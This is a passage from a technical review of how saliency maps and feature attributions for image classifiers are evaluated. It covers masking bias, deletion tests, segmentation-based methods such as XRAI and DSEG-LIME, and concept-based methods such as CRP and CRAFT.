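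Ordinary photographs have no true baseline. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) replaced the black baseline with several images of random noise and averaged the integrated gradients over them. On three image collections and two types of network, this method ranked first among 15 on seven of nine measures, ahead of methods that use image generators and need much more computation. This supports averaging over baselines, but the measures included insertion and deletion tests, which also depend on a choice of substitute pixels.

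### Removing pixels in order of importance

Insertion and deletion tests, which restore or remove the highest-scoring parts of an image first, work on any network and need no human outlines. But the output may change because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on, rather than because the removed pixels mattered. Zhou and colleagues add that a cue can appear useless in removal tests, as in methods that mask one region at a time, when another cue can replace it.

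Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to measure how often such tests rank attribution methods correctly. They ranked eight methods by each test and by $F_1$, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the reported correlations. Sensitivity-N, the third test, removes random sets of pixels and compares each change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

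| Test | Network reacts to unknown colours | Network ignores unknown colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The insertion test fills missing pixels with black, which this network treats as an unknown colour. When the network reacted to unknown colours, the test's ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. With only eight methods, a few changes in rank make a large difference. The two columns also define the correct pixels differently, since the first counts only the most common colour and the second counts all four. And the rankings in the paper's appendix don't reproduce the reported figures. For insertion, they give −0.36 and 0.76 instead of 0.02 and 0.42. In both versions, the test is much less reliable when masking produces unfamiliar images.

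A method can also do well on these tests because its designers optimised it for them. Kavak and Wachinger describe DiffIG, which chooses its path from baseline to image using a reward trained on its own insertion and deletion score. A high score on that test is therefore not independent evidence that DiffIG's maps are faithful.

### Masks that change the answer

Trained networks can react to masks as strongly as the hand-built one. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated categories, including "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". A photograph of a flatworm with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were largely unrelated to the original ones.

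The network's answers changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first, so lost evidence can't explain most of the effect, which they call missingness bias. The bias also appeared with other fill colours and when they removed SLIC superpixels instead of squares. Blurring reduced it, but people could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph, so blurring doesn't remove all the evidence.

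This bias can distort both a map and the test of that map. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for each pair of colours. On the ResNet, these regions agreed little more than randomly chosen ones would. They then removed the top regions according to four maps: the ResNet's own LIME map, one from a separately trained copy, one from a vision transformer and a random map. Removing the regions changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate for all four maps. That result alone can't show whether LIME's maps were poor or the test couldn't distinguish good maps from poor ones.

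Retraining helped settle the question. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with half the squares missing, its own LIME map did better than the other three maps. But the retrained network is a different network, so its maps may not apply to the original.

Vision transformers offer another solution, because they process patches as separate tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the masked patches, so the network received no black squares. Its prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing, and its own LIME map clearly outperformed the others in the removal test. Its maps were also identical for all eight fill colours, but only because dropping a token requires no fill colour.

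In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the choice of mask can matter in medicine. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and ran deletion tests with several kinds of mask. The table gives the model's average confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Patches blocked inside the network |
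|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM seemed no better than a random order. When the researchers instead blocked the patches inside the network, both were clearly better than random, and Grad-CAM was well ahead of HiResCAM. The black they used was far darker than anything in the scans. With three classes, a network that ignored the scan would have an average confidence of about 0.33, so the black patches probably overwhelmed nearly everything else. The network was right on only 57% of test scans, so Grad-CAM's lead may not carry over to better classifiers. The warning about masks doesn't depend on that lead, and it also applies to the coalition metrics described earlier, which use the network's output on masked images.

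### Correcting the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain scan that a network correctly classified as showing a tumour. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure such bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer before and after masking:

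$$B = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of original images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $p_c$ is the share after random masking. If the network classifies half the original scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, $B$ is about 0.37. If the shares don't change, $B$ is 0. The measure can miss errors that balance out, such as ten scans that change from "tumour" to "healthy" while ten others change the other way.

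Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network as it is and adjusts its class scores $z$ after each prediction:

$$z' = Wz + b$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose the numbers in $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted output for a masked image matches the network's output for the original. This adjustment consistently reduced the bias, and with it LIME and SHAP ranked regions more accurately on the brain scans. It takes much less computation than retraining and requires only the network's outputs.

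But the fitting procedure treats "tumour" as the correct answer even when the mask covers the tumour. Although a linear adjustment has limited power to restore an answer when the evidence is gone, it could still make a region's real influence look smaller. The resulting map also reflects the network and the adjustment together, so anyone studying the original network should check that the adjustment hasn't changed which regions matter.

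### Testing the tests

Domeniconi and colleagues used deliberately useless maps to find faults in the scores used to evaluate saliency maps. One popular score, Average Drop, measures how far the class probability falls when only the highlighted parts of an image are kept. A map that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. Even when Average Drop was combined with a penalty for large highlighted areas, a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two scored about as well as real attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

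A test called ROAD (Remove and Debias) gave the useless maps low scores. It replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours, which avoids hard-edged black patches, and compares two orders of removal:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \big[f(x_{\text{least},k}) - f(x_{\text{most},k})\big]$$

In this formula, $f$ is the class probability and $K$ is a set of fractions, such as 20% and 40% of the pixels. The image $x_{\text{least},k}$ is missing the fraction $k$ of pixels with the lowest scores, and $x_{\text{most},k}$ is missing the same fraction with the highest scores. If a map is uninformative, both removals change the class probability by similar amounts, so the difference is small.

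On the images with shapes, Domeniconi and colleagues compared several such scores with how well each map matched the shape. Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the match, and a new score that includes ROAD had the strongest. Average Drop also did worst on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, while ROAD and the new score did about equally well. The FunnyBirds result doesn't depend on the assumption that networks use the whole shape. But like ROAD, the FunnyBirds benchmark removes parts of the image and checks how the output changes, so we should expect some agreement between them.

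Jaheen applied a similar test to the mammograms. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the malignancy score more than removing the least salient first. This test is easy to pass, because the map's order only has to be better than the reverse order. Grad-CAM's brightest point missed the lesion in about half of the same views, so a map can pass a faithfulness test without pointing at the cancer.

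## Do better segmentations make explanations more faithful?

Changing the regions can improve a saliency map more than changing the formula that scores them. Pihlgren and Främling found this by testing more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling, formula and smoothing on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. They divided each photograph into either a seven-by-seven grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels.

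Their measure resembles the ROAD test. A result of 15 means that removing the least important pixels first left the class probability, on average, 15 percentage points higher than removing the most important pixels first. The table gives the averages for four formulas. PDA (prediction difference analysis) uses the average drop in the output when a region is hidden, and RISE uses the average output when the region is visible.

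| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per region, switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula made a difference of at most 1.3 points in any row. Neither segmentation uses the network, so the gain suggests that colour edges are, on average, closer than grid lines to the edges of whatever the networks respond to, though they may still not be close.

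The scores per pixel come from soft masks, which fade out towards a region's border. If $w_s$ is the score of region $s$ and $M_s^p$ is how strongly masking that region alters pixel $p$, the pixel's score is

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

A pixel near a border gets a blend of the neighbouring regions' scores. Some of the improvement may come from the test itself, because with one score per region, about a thousand pixels tie, and the test removes tied pixels in an arbitrary order.

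The number of masked images made a bigger difference than the segmentation. With LIME's formula and random masks, the average rose from 6.8 with 50 masked images to 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. Someone with a poor LIME map might do better to use more masked images before looking for better regions.

An early study appears to show a much larger effect of segmentation. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells and compared LIME's top region with an area a person had marked as relevant. On 85 infected cells, the average overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default Quickshift, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, which treats the image as a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points.

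But the researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, so the figures measure how closely each algorithm can fit a person's marking, not whether the network relied on the marked area. An overlap of 0.98 between a superpixel and a hand-marked area is also surprisingly high, and may be because the calculation counted the background as agreement.

### Regions shaped like objects

Superpixels often cut an object into pieces or join part of it to the background. To avoid this, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduced DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's superpixels with regions from Segment Anything. It starts with the masks that Segment Anything produces for everything in the picture. These often overlap, because there may be one mask for a car and another for its door. DSEG-LIME discards masks smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the door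 below the car. It then assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. Users can also have it split the highest-scoring objects into their parts and score those.

The researchers compared five segmentations on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the EfficientNetB4 network. Segment Anything gave 21 regions on average, so they adjusted the other algorithms to give about as many. They highlighted at most three regions per image. They also asked 87 people to rate the maps for 20 of the images from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for standard LIME.

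| Regions | Images where removing the highlighted area changed the answer | Images where the highlighted area alone kept the answer | Size of the highlighted area | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

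Segment Anything had a large lead when the test removed the highlighted area, but not when it kept only that area. One likely reason is that hiding a whole dog removes every cue on the dog, so the answer tends to change no matter which cue the network was using. Hiding two or three fragments leaves other cues in place. The removal result shows that the object contained enough of the evidence, but not that the network used the whole object or that the object's outline mattered. Segment Anything's highlighted areas were also somewhat larger, which may have contributed to its lead.

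Another removal test, which deletes regions one by one, gave a mixed result. With standard LIME, Segment Anything did worse than SLIC, scoring 1.12 against 0.81 (lower is better). With three modified versions of LIME, Segment Anything scored between 0.44 and 0.50 and was clearly ahead. Most other measures hardly changed between the four versions, so the 1.12 may be an error. Knab and colleagues report that Segment Anything's advantage was less evident for a ResNet, which takes smaller images.

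*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets a person choose the regions. It is meant for images that colour-based algorithms segment badly, such as pictures of zebras, pictures of partly hidden objects and many medical scans. The user draws an outline or uploads a mask, and the software divides the inside and the outside separately into smaller regions, so no region crosses the outline.

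The user can also change the outlined area's colour, shape or position and run the network again. In one example, a network classified a photographed mole as a melanocytic naevus, a common harmless type, with 55% probability. Changing the mole's colour switched the top answer to a benign keratosis, with 99.8% probability. Enlarging the mole made melanoma the top answer, with 53% probability, and removing the hairs in the picture also made melanoma the top answer.

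These edits give information that no choice of regions can, because they change one property of an area and leave the others largely unchanged. Masking the mole would have removed its colour and shape together. However, the example is a single photograph, and the network was right on only 65% of cases, so the network's answers may change easily.

### The case for and against recognisable regions

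People find object-shaped regions much easier to read, as the ratings show. A doctor can check a statement about a lesion more easily than one about forty fragments of skin. When the question is whether a network depends on a lesion at all, masking the whole lesion is the right experiment, even if no learned feature corresponds to it. An object-sized region also covers cues that can replace each other, such as a dog's two ears, so masking it removes them together.

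Another argument is that a few large regions need fewer masked images and give more stable scores than many small ones. This is sound, but it applies whether or not the regions are meaningful. Knab and colleagues ran LIME 16 times on each image. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.010 with Segment Anything and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other algorithms, which had about as many regions. They report that the difference grows when there are more regions.

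Object-shaped regions can make a map more convincing without making it more accurate. Segment Anything would probably separate the terrier from the lawn better than SLIC does, but it might still include the hairs hanging among the blades of grass in the lawn. The fur would also get the same score as the nose, eyes and collar, which this classifier ignores. The map would look the same for a classifier that recognised the dog by its outline, so viewers who expect networks to recognise whole objects would see their belief confirmed whichever features the classifier used.

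People's ratings can't correct this error, because the raters don't know what the network computes. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a model works, so they added tests on the network's output. Segment Anything's success on the hand-built colour-counting network doesn't settle the question either, because none of that network's features crossed an outline.

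### Combining several segmentations

To avoid relying on a single segmentation, *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) runs the Felzenszwalb algorithm six times with different settings, which produces regions of many sizes. It widens each region by five pixels to include the edges around it. Every part of the image then belongs to several overlapping regions.

To score these regions, XRAI calculates integrated gradients for every pixel, using both a black and a white baseline so that dark pixels can get credit too. It then builds up a highlighted area, $M$, by repeatedly adding the region $s$ whose new pixels have the highest average score:

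$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the region not yet in the highlighted area. (The published results use a slight variant.) The method ranks regions by the order in which they join this area. It takes the possible borders from colours in the image, but uses the network's pixel scores to choose among them.

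Kapishnikov and colleagues justify adding up pixel scores with a hypothetical two-pixel model. Its output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and at most 0.5 otherwise, so both pixels matter. But integrated gradients can give one of them a score of zero, because the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from this image. The sum of the two scores doesn't have this problem, since it always equals the output minus its value at the baseline. A sum can also hide real influences, though, as it did in the contrast model $10\,x_1 - 10\,x_2$.

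The researchers tested XRAI by starting with a blurred photograph and sharpening the highest-scoring areas first. They plotted the class probability against the amount of information restored, which they estimated from the size of the compressed image file. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. The table shows the main results, where higher numbers are better. The last column uses the same pixel scores as XRAI but no regions.

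| Test | XRAI | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening, ResNet-50 | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.575 |
| Sharpening, Inception | 0.720 | 0.703 | 0.601 |
| Match with object outlines ($F_1$) | 0.786 | 0.715 | 0.681 |

Combining pixels into regions clearly improved results in the sharpening test. The size of the gain is uncertain because a speckled map restores many tiny sharp fragments, which take up more space in a compressed file and don't look like an ordinary photograph.

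XRAI matched the objects much better than Grad-CAM did, but the two methods scored nearly the same when judged by the network's output. So tight outlines had no clear advantage over Grad-CAM's blurry patches in finding the parts of the image these networks needed.

### Splitting regions where the scores are high

LIME can't correct a bad segmentation after it has started masking. Two methods from February 2026 instead arrange regions in a tree, from the whole image down to single pixels, and calculate Owen values, which divide a region's credit among its parts. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build their tree from the bottom up. They start with single pixels and keep merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

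$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i, T_j) = r^2 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{p}$$

The term $r^2$ measures the range of colours in the merged region, $a$ is its area, and $p$ is its perimeter. Regions with similar colours and compact shapes therefore merge first. The explanation then starts with the whole image, splits it into two parts, and measures each part's effect both when the other part is visible and when it is hidden. It keeps splitting the parts with the highest scores until it has used up a fixed number of runs of the network.

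Good early splits matter because the number of tests grows quickly with depth. A complete tree has $2^d$ regions at depth $d$, and testing each one in $2^d$ settings of the rest of the image makes $4^d$ cases. SHAP's own software uses a similar tree but always cuts rectangles in half, so it may need many cuts to reach the edge of a bird, whereas a colour-based tree can often isolate the bird after a few.

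Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees in seven experiments. The colour-based tree did better on average in insertion and deletion tests and in overlap with human masks. The exceptions were small. On a ResNet-50, for example, the rectangle-based tree did slightly better at insertion but worse at deletion. These results are better evidence of faithfulness than overlap alone, although insertion and deletion tests have the problems with unfamiliar images described earlier.

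One experiment replaced the network with an ideal model whose output is the visible share of the object:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the object as a person outlined it. The correct score is $1/|G|$ for every pixel of the object and zero elsewhere. With the same number of runs, the colour-based tree came closer to the object's outline than the rectangles did. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased because nobody has to guess what the model uses, but they chose a model that uses exactly what a person outlined. The result shows that following colour edges finds object outlines quickly. It can't show whether explanations that follow those outlines are faithful to a network that uses something else. A model that depended only on the bird's beak, or on a texture shared by the bird and its branch, would have been a harder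 test.

Comparison with human masks also supported the choice of distance formula, since removing the colour term reduced the overlap with objects by 13% on one measure and 24% on another. In a small study, 20 graduate students ranked four kinds of map for four images and put ShapBPT first 51% of the time, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM. They said they liked its crisp, clean appearance.

The other tree-based method uses the network to decide which regions belong together. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, first cut the image along strong edges. They then show the network each region alone, with the rest of the image filled with an average value, and merge neighbours that produce similar outputs. The cost of merging regions $G_i$ and $G_j$ is

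$$w_{ij} = |f(G_i) - f(G_j)|$$

where $f(G_i)$ is the output for region $G_i$ alone. Two patches of fur that each look like a dog to the network would therefore merge early.

This rule uses the network's behaviour, but it can't detect features that need several regions at once. In the model $12\,x_2x_3$, each of the four pixels alone gives an output of zero, so the rule scores every merge equally and doesn't favour joining pixels 2 and 3, which form the model's only feature. In the contrast model $10\,x_1 - 10\,x_2$, it would keep pixels 1 and 2 apart because one alone gives 10 and the other −10, even though they belong together.

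The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues' guarantee. They want a tree in which any region containing a part that the network labels "dog" is also labeled "dog". Their proof assumes that the output for a merged region is about the average of the outputs for its parts. For pixels 2 and 3 in the first model, that average is 0, but the true output is 12. A larger region may also include a second animal that makes another category more likely.

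The main comparison scored the maps mostly against human annotations. On a ResNet-50, O-Shap had an average overlap of 0.34 with object masks, compared with 0.28 for ordinary SHAP. SHAP did better on bounding boxes, scoring 0.61 against O-Shap's 0.47. O-Shap differs from a colour-based tree mainly in merging regions by the network's output, and neither result can show whether this made the explanation more faithful.

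### Regions drawn from activations

A network's activations can also supply the regions. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) enlarges the activation maps of several layers to the size of the image, so that each pixel has a list of numbers, one from each map. The method rescales the numbers so that no layer dominates, then groups pixels with similar lists into a chosen number of regions, called Neuro-Activated Superpixels.

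These regions don't always match objects or areas of one colour. One photograph shows a person beside a car, but none of the classifier's ten categories was for people. SLIC and Felzenszwalb made separate regions for parts of the person, whereas the activation-based method grouped the person with the car's wheels. The researchers inferred from this that the network did not treat the person as useful information. However, using more groups gave the person a separate region, and changing the random starting point of the sorting also changed the result, so a single segmentation is weak evidence for such a conclusion.

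Grouping the activations from many bird photographs together produced one group that contained heads, tails, eyes, long feathers and a watermark. An object segmenter would be unlikely to group a watermark with feathers. The grouping suggests that the network responds similarly to the watermark and the bird parts, which could alert someone to a possible shortcut.

Similar activations don't necessarily have similar effects on the answer, though. The sorting includes every activation map in the chosen layers, even those that later layers don't use for the category in question. Enlarging a coarse grid can also misplace a region's borders, as it does in Grad-CAM.

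The evaluation had two main parts. In the first, the researchers averaged existing saliency maps over the activation-based regions and used the results to draw boxes around birds. With a ResNet-18 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, this raised the share of boxes that overlapped at least 70% with the human annotation from 9.9% to 31.0%. Averaging over SLIC regions raised it only to 11.0%. In the second part, they removed the least important areas first and measured how high the class score stayed. The activation-based regions did better than SLIC regions with three of the five saliency methods, equally well with a fourth, and worse with LRP (61.3 against 69.3). The researchers describe the scores for the two kinds of regions in this second test as similar, so the activation-based regions had a clearer advantage in finding birds than in keeping the class score high.

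Boubekki and colleagues then cast doubt on the second test. They searched directly for an order of removal that would keep the score high for as long as possible. For one photograph, the order they found removed the bird first, and the network still recognised the bird from the shape of the hole. A map that ranked the bird as least important could therefore do very well on the test.

### Learning the groups

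All the methods described so far leave the network's predictions unchanged and give each pixel one final score. Sum-of-Parts (You et al.) instead makes the groups part of the prediction and lets them overlap. The paper proves that overlap can be necessary for an exact explanation.

Sum-of-Parts has three components. The first uses the whole image to select up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image's patches. The second is an existing network, whose parameters stay fixed, that makes a separate prediction from each group with the other patches masked. The third gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the groups' predictions. Only the first and third components need training, and they learn from the image labels alone, without human outlines.

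Sum-of-Parts gives explanations that add up exactly, but it is less accurate than the original vision transformer. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks, it was wrong on 26.7% of images, compared with 9.7% for the transformer. It still had a lower error rate than any of 14 alternatives that also predict from selected parts of the image. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, was wrong on 50.1%.

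Given the two error rates, the old and new predictors must give different answers on at least 17% of the images. Sum-of-Parts can't explain the original network's answers on those images, and even where the answers match, the two predictors may have reached them differently. So Sum-of-Parts is more useful to someone willing to use the new predictor than to someone auditing the old one.

The groups that Sum-of-Parts learned overlapped with human object masks more than the alternatives did, averaging 0.63 against 0.51 for the next best. This is more informative than the same result for DSEG-LIME because Sum-of-Parts learned its groups without being given outlines. The overlap suggests that objects are often useful units for this predictor. The groups also covered more of the object when the prediction was correct (64.9%) than when it was wrong (57.3%), so reliance on the background may explain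 some of the errors.

The component that selects the groups has access to the whole image, so it could infer the category and encode it in the shape of the mask, whatever the visible patches contained. To check for this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the category from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for masks made from the maps of one gradient method. This is good evidence that the mask shapes don't encode the category in a simple way, although a more powerful network might find a pattern that this one missed.

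The researchers also tried Sum-of-Parts on simulated maps of matter in the universe, which contain no everyday objects. The groups corresponded to structures cosmologists recognise, namely voids, which contain little matter, and dense clusters. On average, voids contributed 50.7% to the prediction of the universe's matter density and clusters 34.0%. Accuracy fell here too, with average squared error rising from 0.009 to 0.025.

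Adding groups improved accuracy on ImageNet-S only up to about five groups. Each group still passes through the whole network, so this doesn't mean the original network computes five features. If a group covers the terrier's back, its weight shows how much that part of the picture contributed, but not whether the network responded to the fur's texture, its colour or the curve of the back.

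## Can explanations start from the features the network learned?

The saliency methods described so far begin with parts of the picture and measure how much each part affects the output. Feature-based methods instead begin by finding units inside the network, such as a single filter or a recurring combination of activations. They then measure each unit's effect on the output and finally show where in the image the unit is active. In the terrier photograph, such a method might find a unit that responds to wavy brown fur and show that switching it off lowers the dog score. It could then mark the fur on the picture, including the hairs among the blades of grass, without anyone drawing a border between the dog and the lawn.

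### "Where" and "what"

The main argument for starting from learned features is that knowing where a feature is doesn't tell you what it is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a network that correctly classified a bird as a northern flicker. The saliency map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. Maps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, so they hardly explain why the network chose one species over another. Better regions can't solve this, because a dog's shape, fur and colour all belong to the same region.

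Studies with people suggest that heat maps are often less useful than they look. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether a classifier's answers were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the answer and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted category. A third of the test images contained small changes designed to fool the network.

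| Information in addition to the network's confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. The similar images helped with everyday objects but hurt with dog breeds, so examples aren't a general solution either. Heat maps did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs, where they raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. But a map of the most noticeable object also helped there, even though the program that made it had no access to the classifier. So some of the benefit may come from pointing out the object rather than explaining the network.

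Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. The study had 1,150 participants, and the usefulness of attribution methods varied widely across its three tasks. Fel (2024) concludes in *Sparks of Explainability* that the maps are good enough to reveal biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. These results fit the argument about "where" and "what" but don't prove it, because a map can also be unhelpful if it marks the wrong place.

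### A separate map for each filter

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues propose, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network. CRP stops at a chosen layer, keeps only the relevance that belongs to one channel (the output of one filter), and passes that part on to the pixels. At the chosen layer, the rule for a unit $i$ in the layer below becomes

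$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

As before, $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to unit $j$. The new term, $\delta_{jc}$, is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The pixel scores on the resulting map add up to the channel's share of the class score.

CRP's maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary map, so they can show influences that cancel in the total. Suppose a pixel on the terrier's ear gets $+3$ through a channel for fur and $-3$ through a channel for something that counts against "dog". The ordinary map leaves the pixel blank, but the two channel maps show both effects.

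A map for channel 210 is of little use until someone knows what the channel responds to. Researchers usually look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, because a strong activation may have little effect on the prediction. For the northern flicker, these images suggested that different channels responded to dots, a red spot and black eyes. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head.

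Another case involves a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The most relevant filters in the watermark's area responded to thin white strokes, usually in written characters. The researchers set the 20 most relevant filters to zero one after another and concluded that the watermark had helped the network but had not determined its answer. One of these filters was also relevant for photographs of whistles, mops and screws, many of which had similar faint watermarks. It was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so the learned feature is closer to "thin white lines" than to "watermark". Few people listing parts in advance would have grouped whiskers, webs and lettering.

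Filters that respond to the same places can also have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters that responded to buttons. On a picture of a remote control, two filters for round buttons counted in favour of the correct answer, one for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance. Maps of where the filters were active looked partly alike, so they would not have shown this difference.

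To test whether CRP helps people, the researchers trained one network to use a black border around the image and another to ignore it. For each explanation method, 25 participants judged from the explanations whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
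| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the people who used integrated gradients learned almost nothing from it, yet they reported the highest confidence. People rated CRP the least clear method, although they did best with it. The test is a little easier than a real audit because participants knew which cue to look for. The border is also always in the same place, so the result is better evidence that CRP helps people find a known shortcut than that it helps them identify an unknown feature.

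### Concepts made of several filters

Achtibat and colleagues mostly treat each filter as one concept, but they accept that several filters may encode a concept together. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) looks for such combinations. Fel and colleagues take images for which the network gives the same answer, right or wrong, and cut random rectangular crops from them. They enlarge each crop to the network's input size so that they don't have to fill the rest of the picture with grey or black.

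The network's activations for the crops go into a table $A$, with one row per crop and one column per channel. CRAFT then approximates this table as a product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \geq 0,\quad W \geq 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a fixed combination of channels, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, suppose fur activates three channels with strengths $(2, 1, 0)$ and grass activates them with strengths $(0, 1, 3)$. A crop with both might give $(2, 2, 3)$, which is one unit of fur plus one unit of grass. The second channel belongs to both concepts, so someone who studied it alone would find a confusing mixture of fur and grass.

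To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1 and records how the class score $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the average share of the variation that remains when those numbers are fixed. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$, the indices are the same, so they don't show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

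Replacing regions with concepts still requires a rule for assigning shared credit when concepts interact. If $Y = M_1M_2$, each concept has an index of $4/7$, and the total is more than 1 because each index includes their full joint effect. A Shapley value would divide that effect between them.

Finally, CRAFT uses an existing saliency method such as Grad-CAM to show where each concept appears in the image. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and the kind of trousers people wear to clear snow. A normal heat map would not have suggested that explanation.

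They also tested CRAFT on the three tasks from the study by Colin and colleagues. The score is how accurately people who had studied images with explanations predicted the network's answers, divided by the accuracy of people who had studied the same images without explanations.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Fossil-leaf research images | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
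| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias, people shown the full version of CRAFT, which gives both concepts and their locations, predicted about 94% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM and 62% without explanations. People shown only the concepts did about as well as people shown only locations from Grad-CAM. On leaves, the gain over a plain gradient was small. On foxes, a task chosen to represent complicated failures, no explanation helped, and people with CRAFT did worse than people with none.

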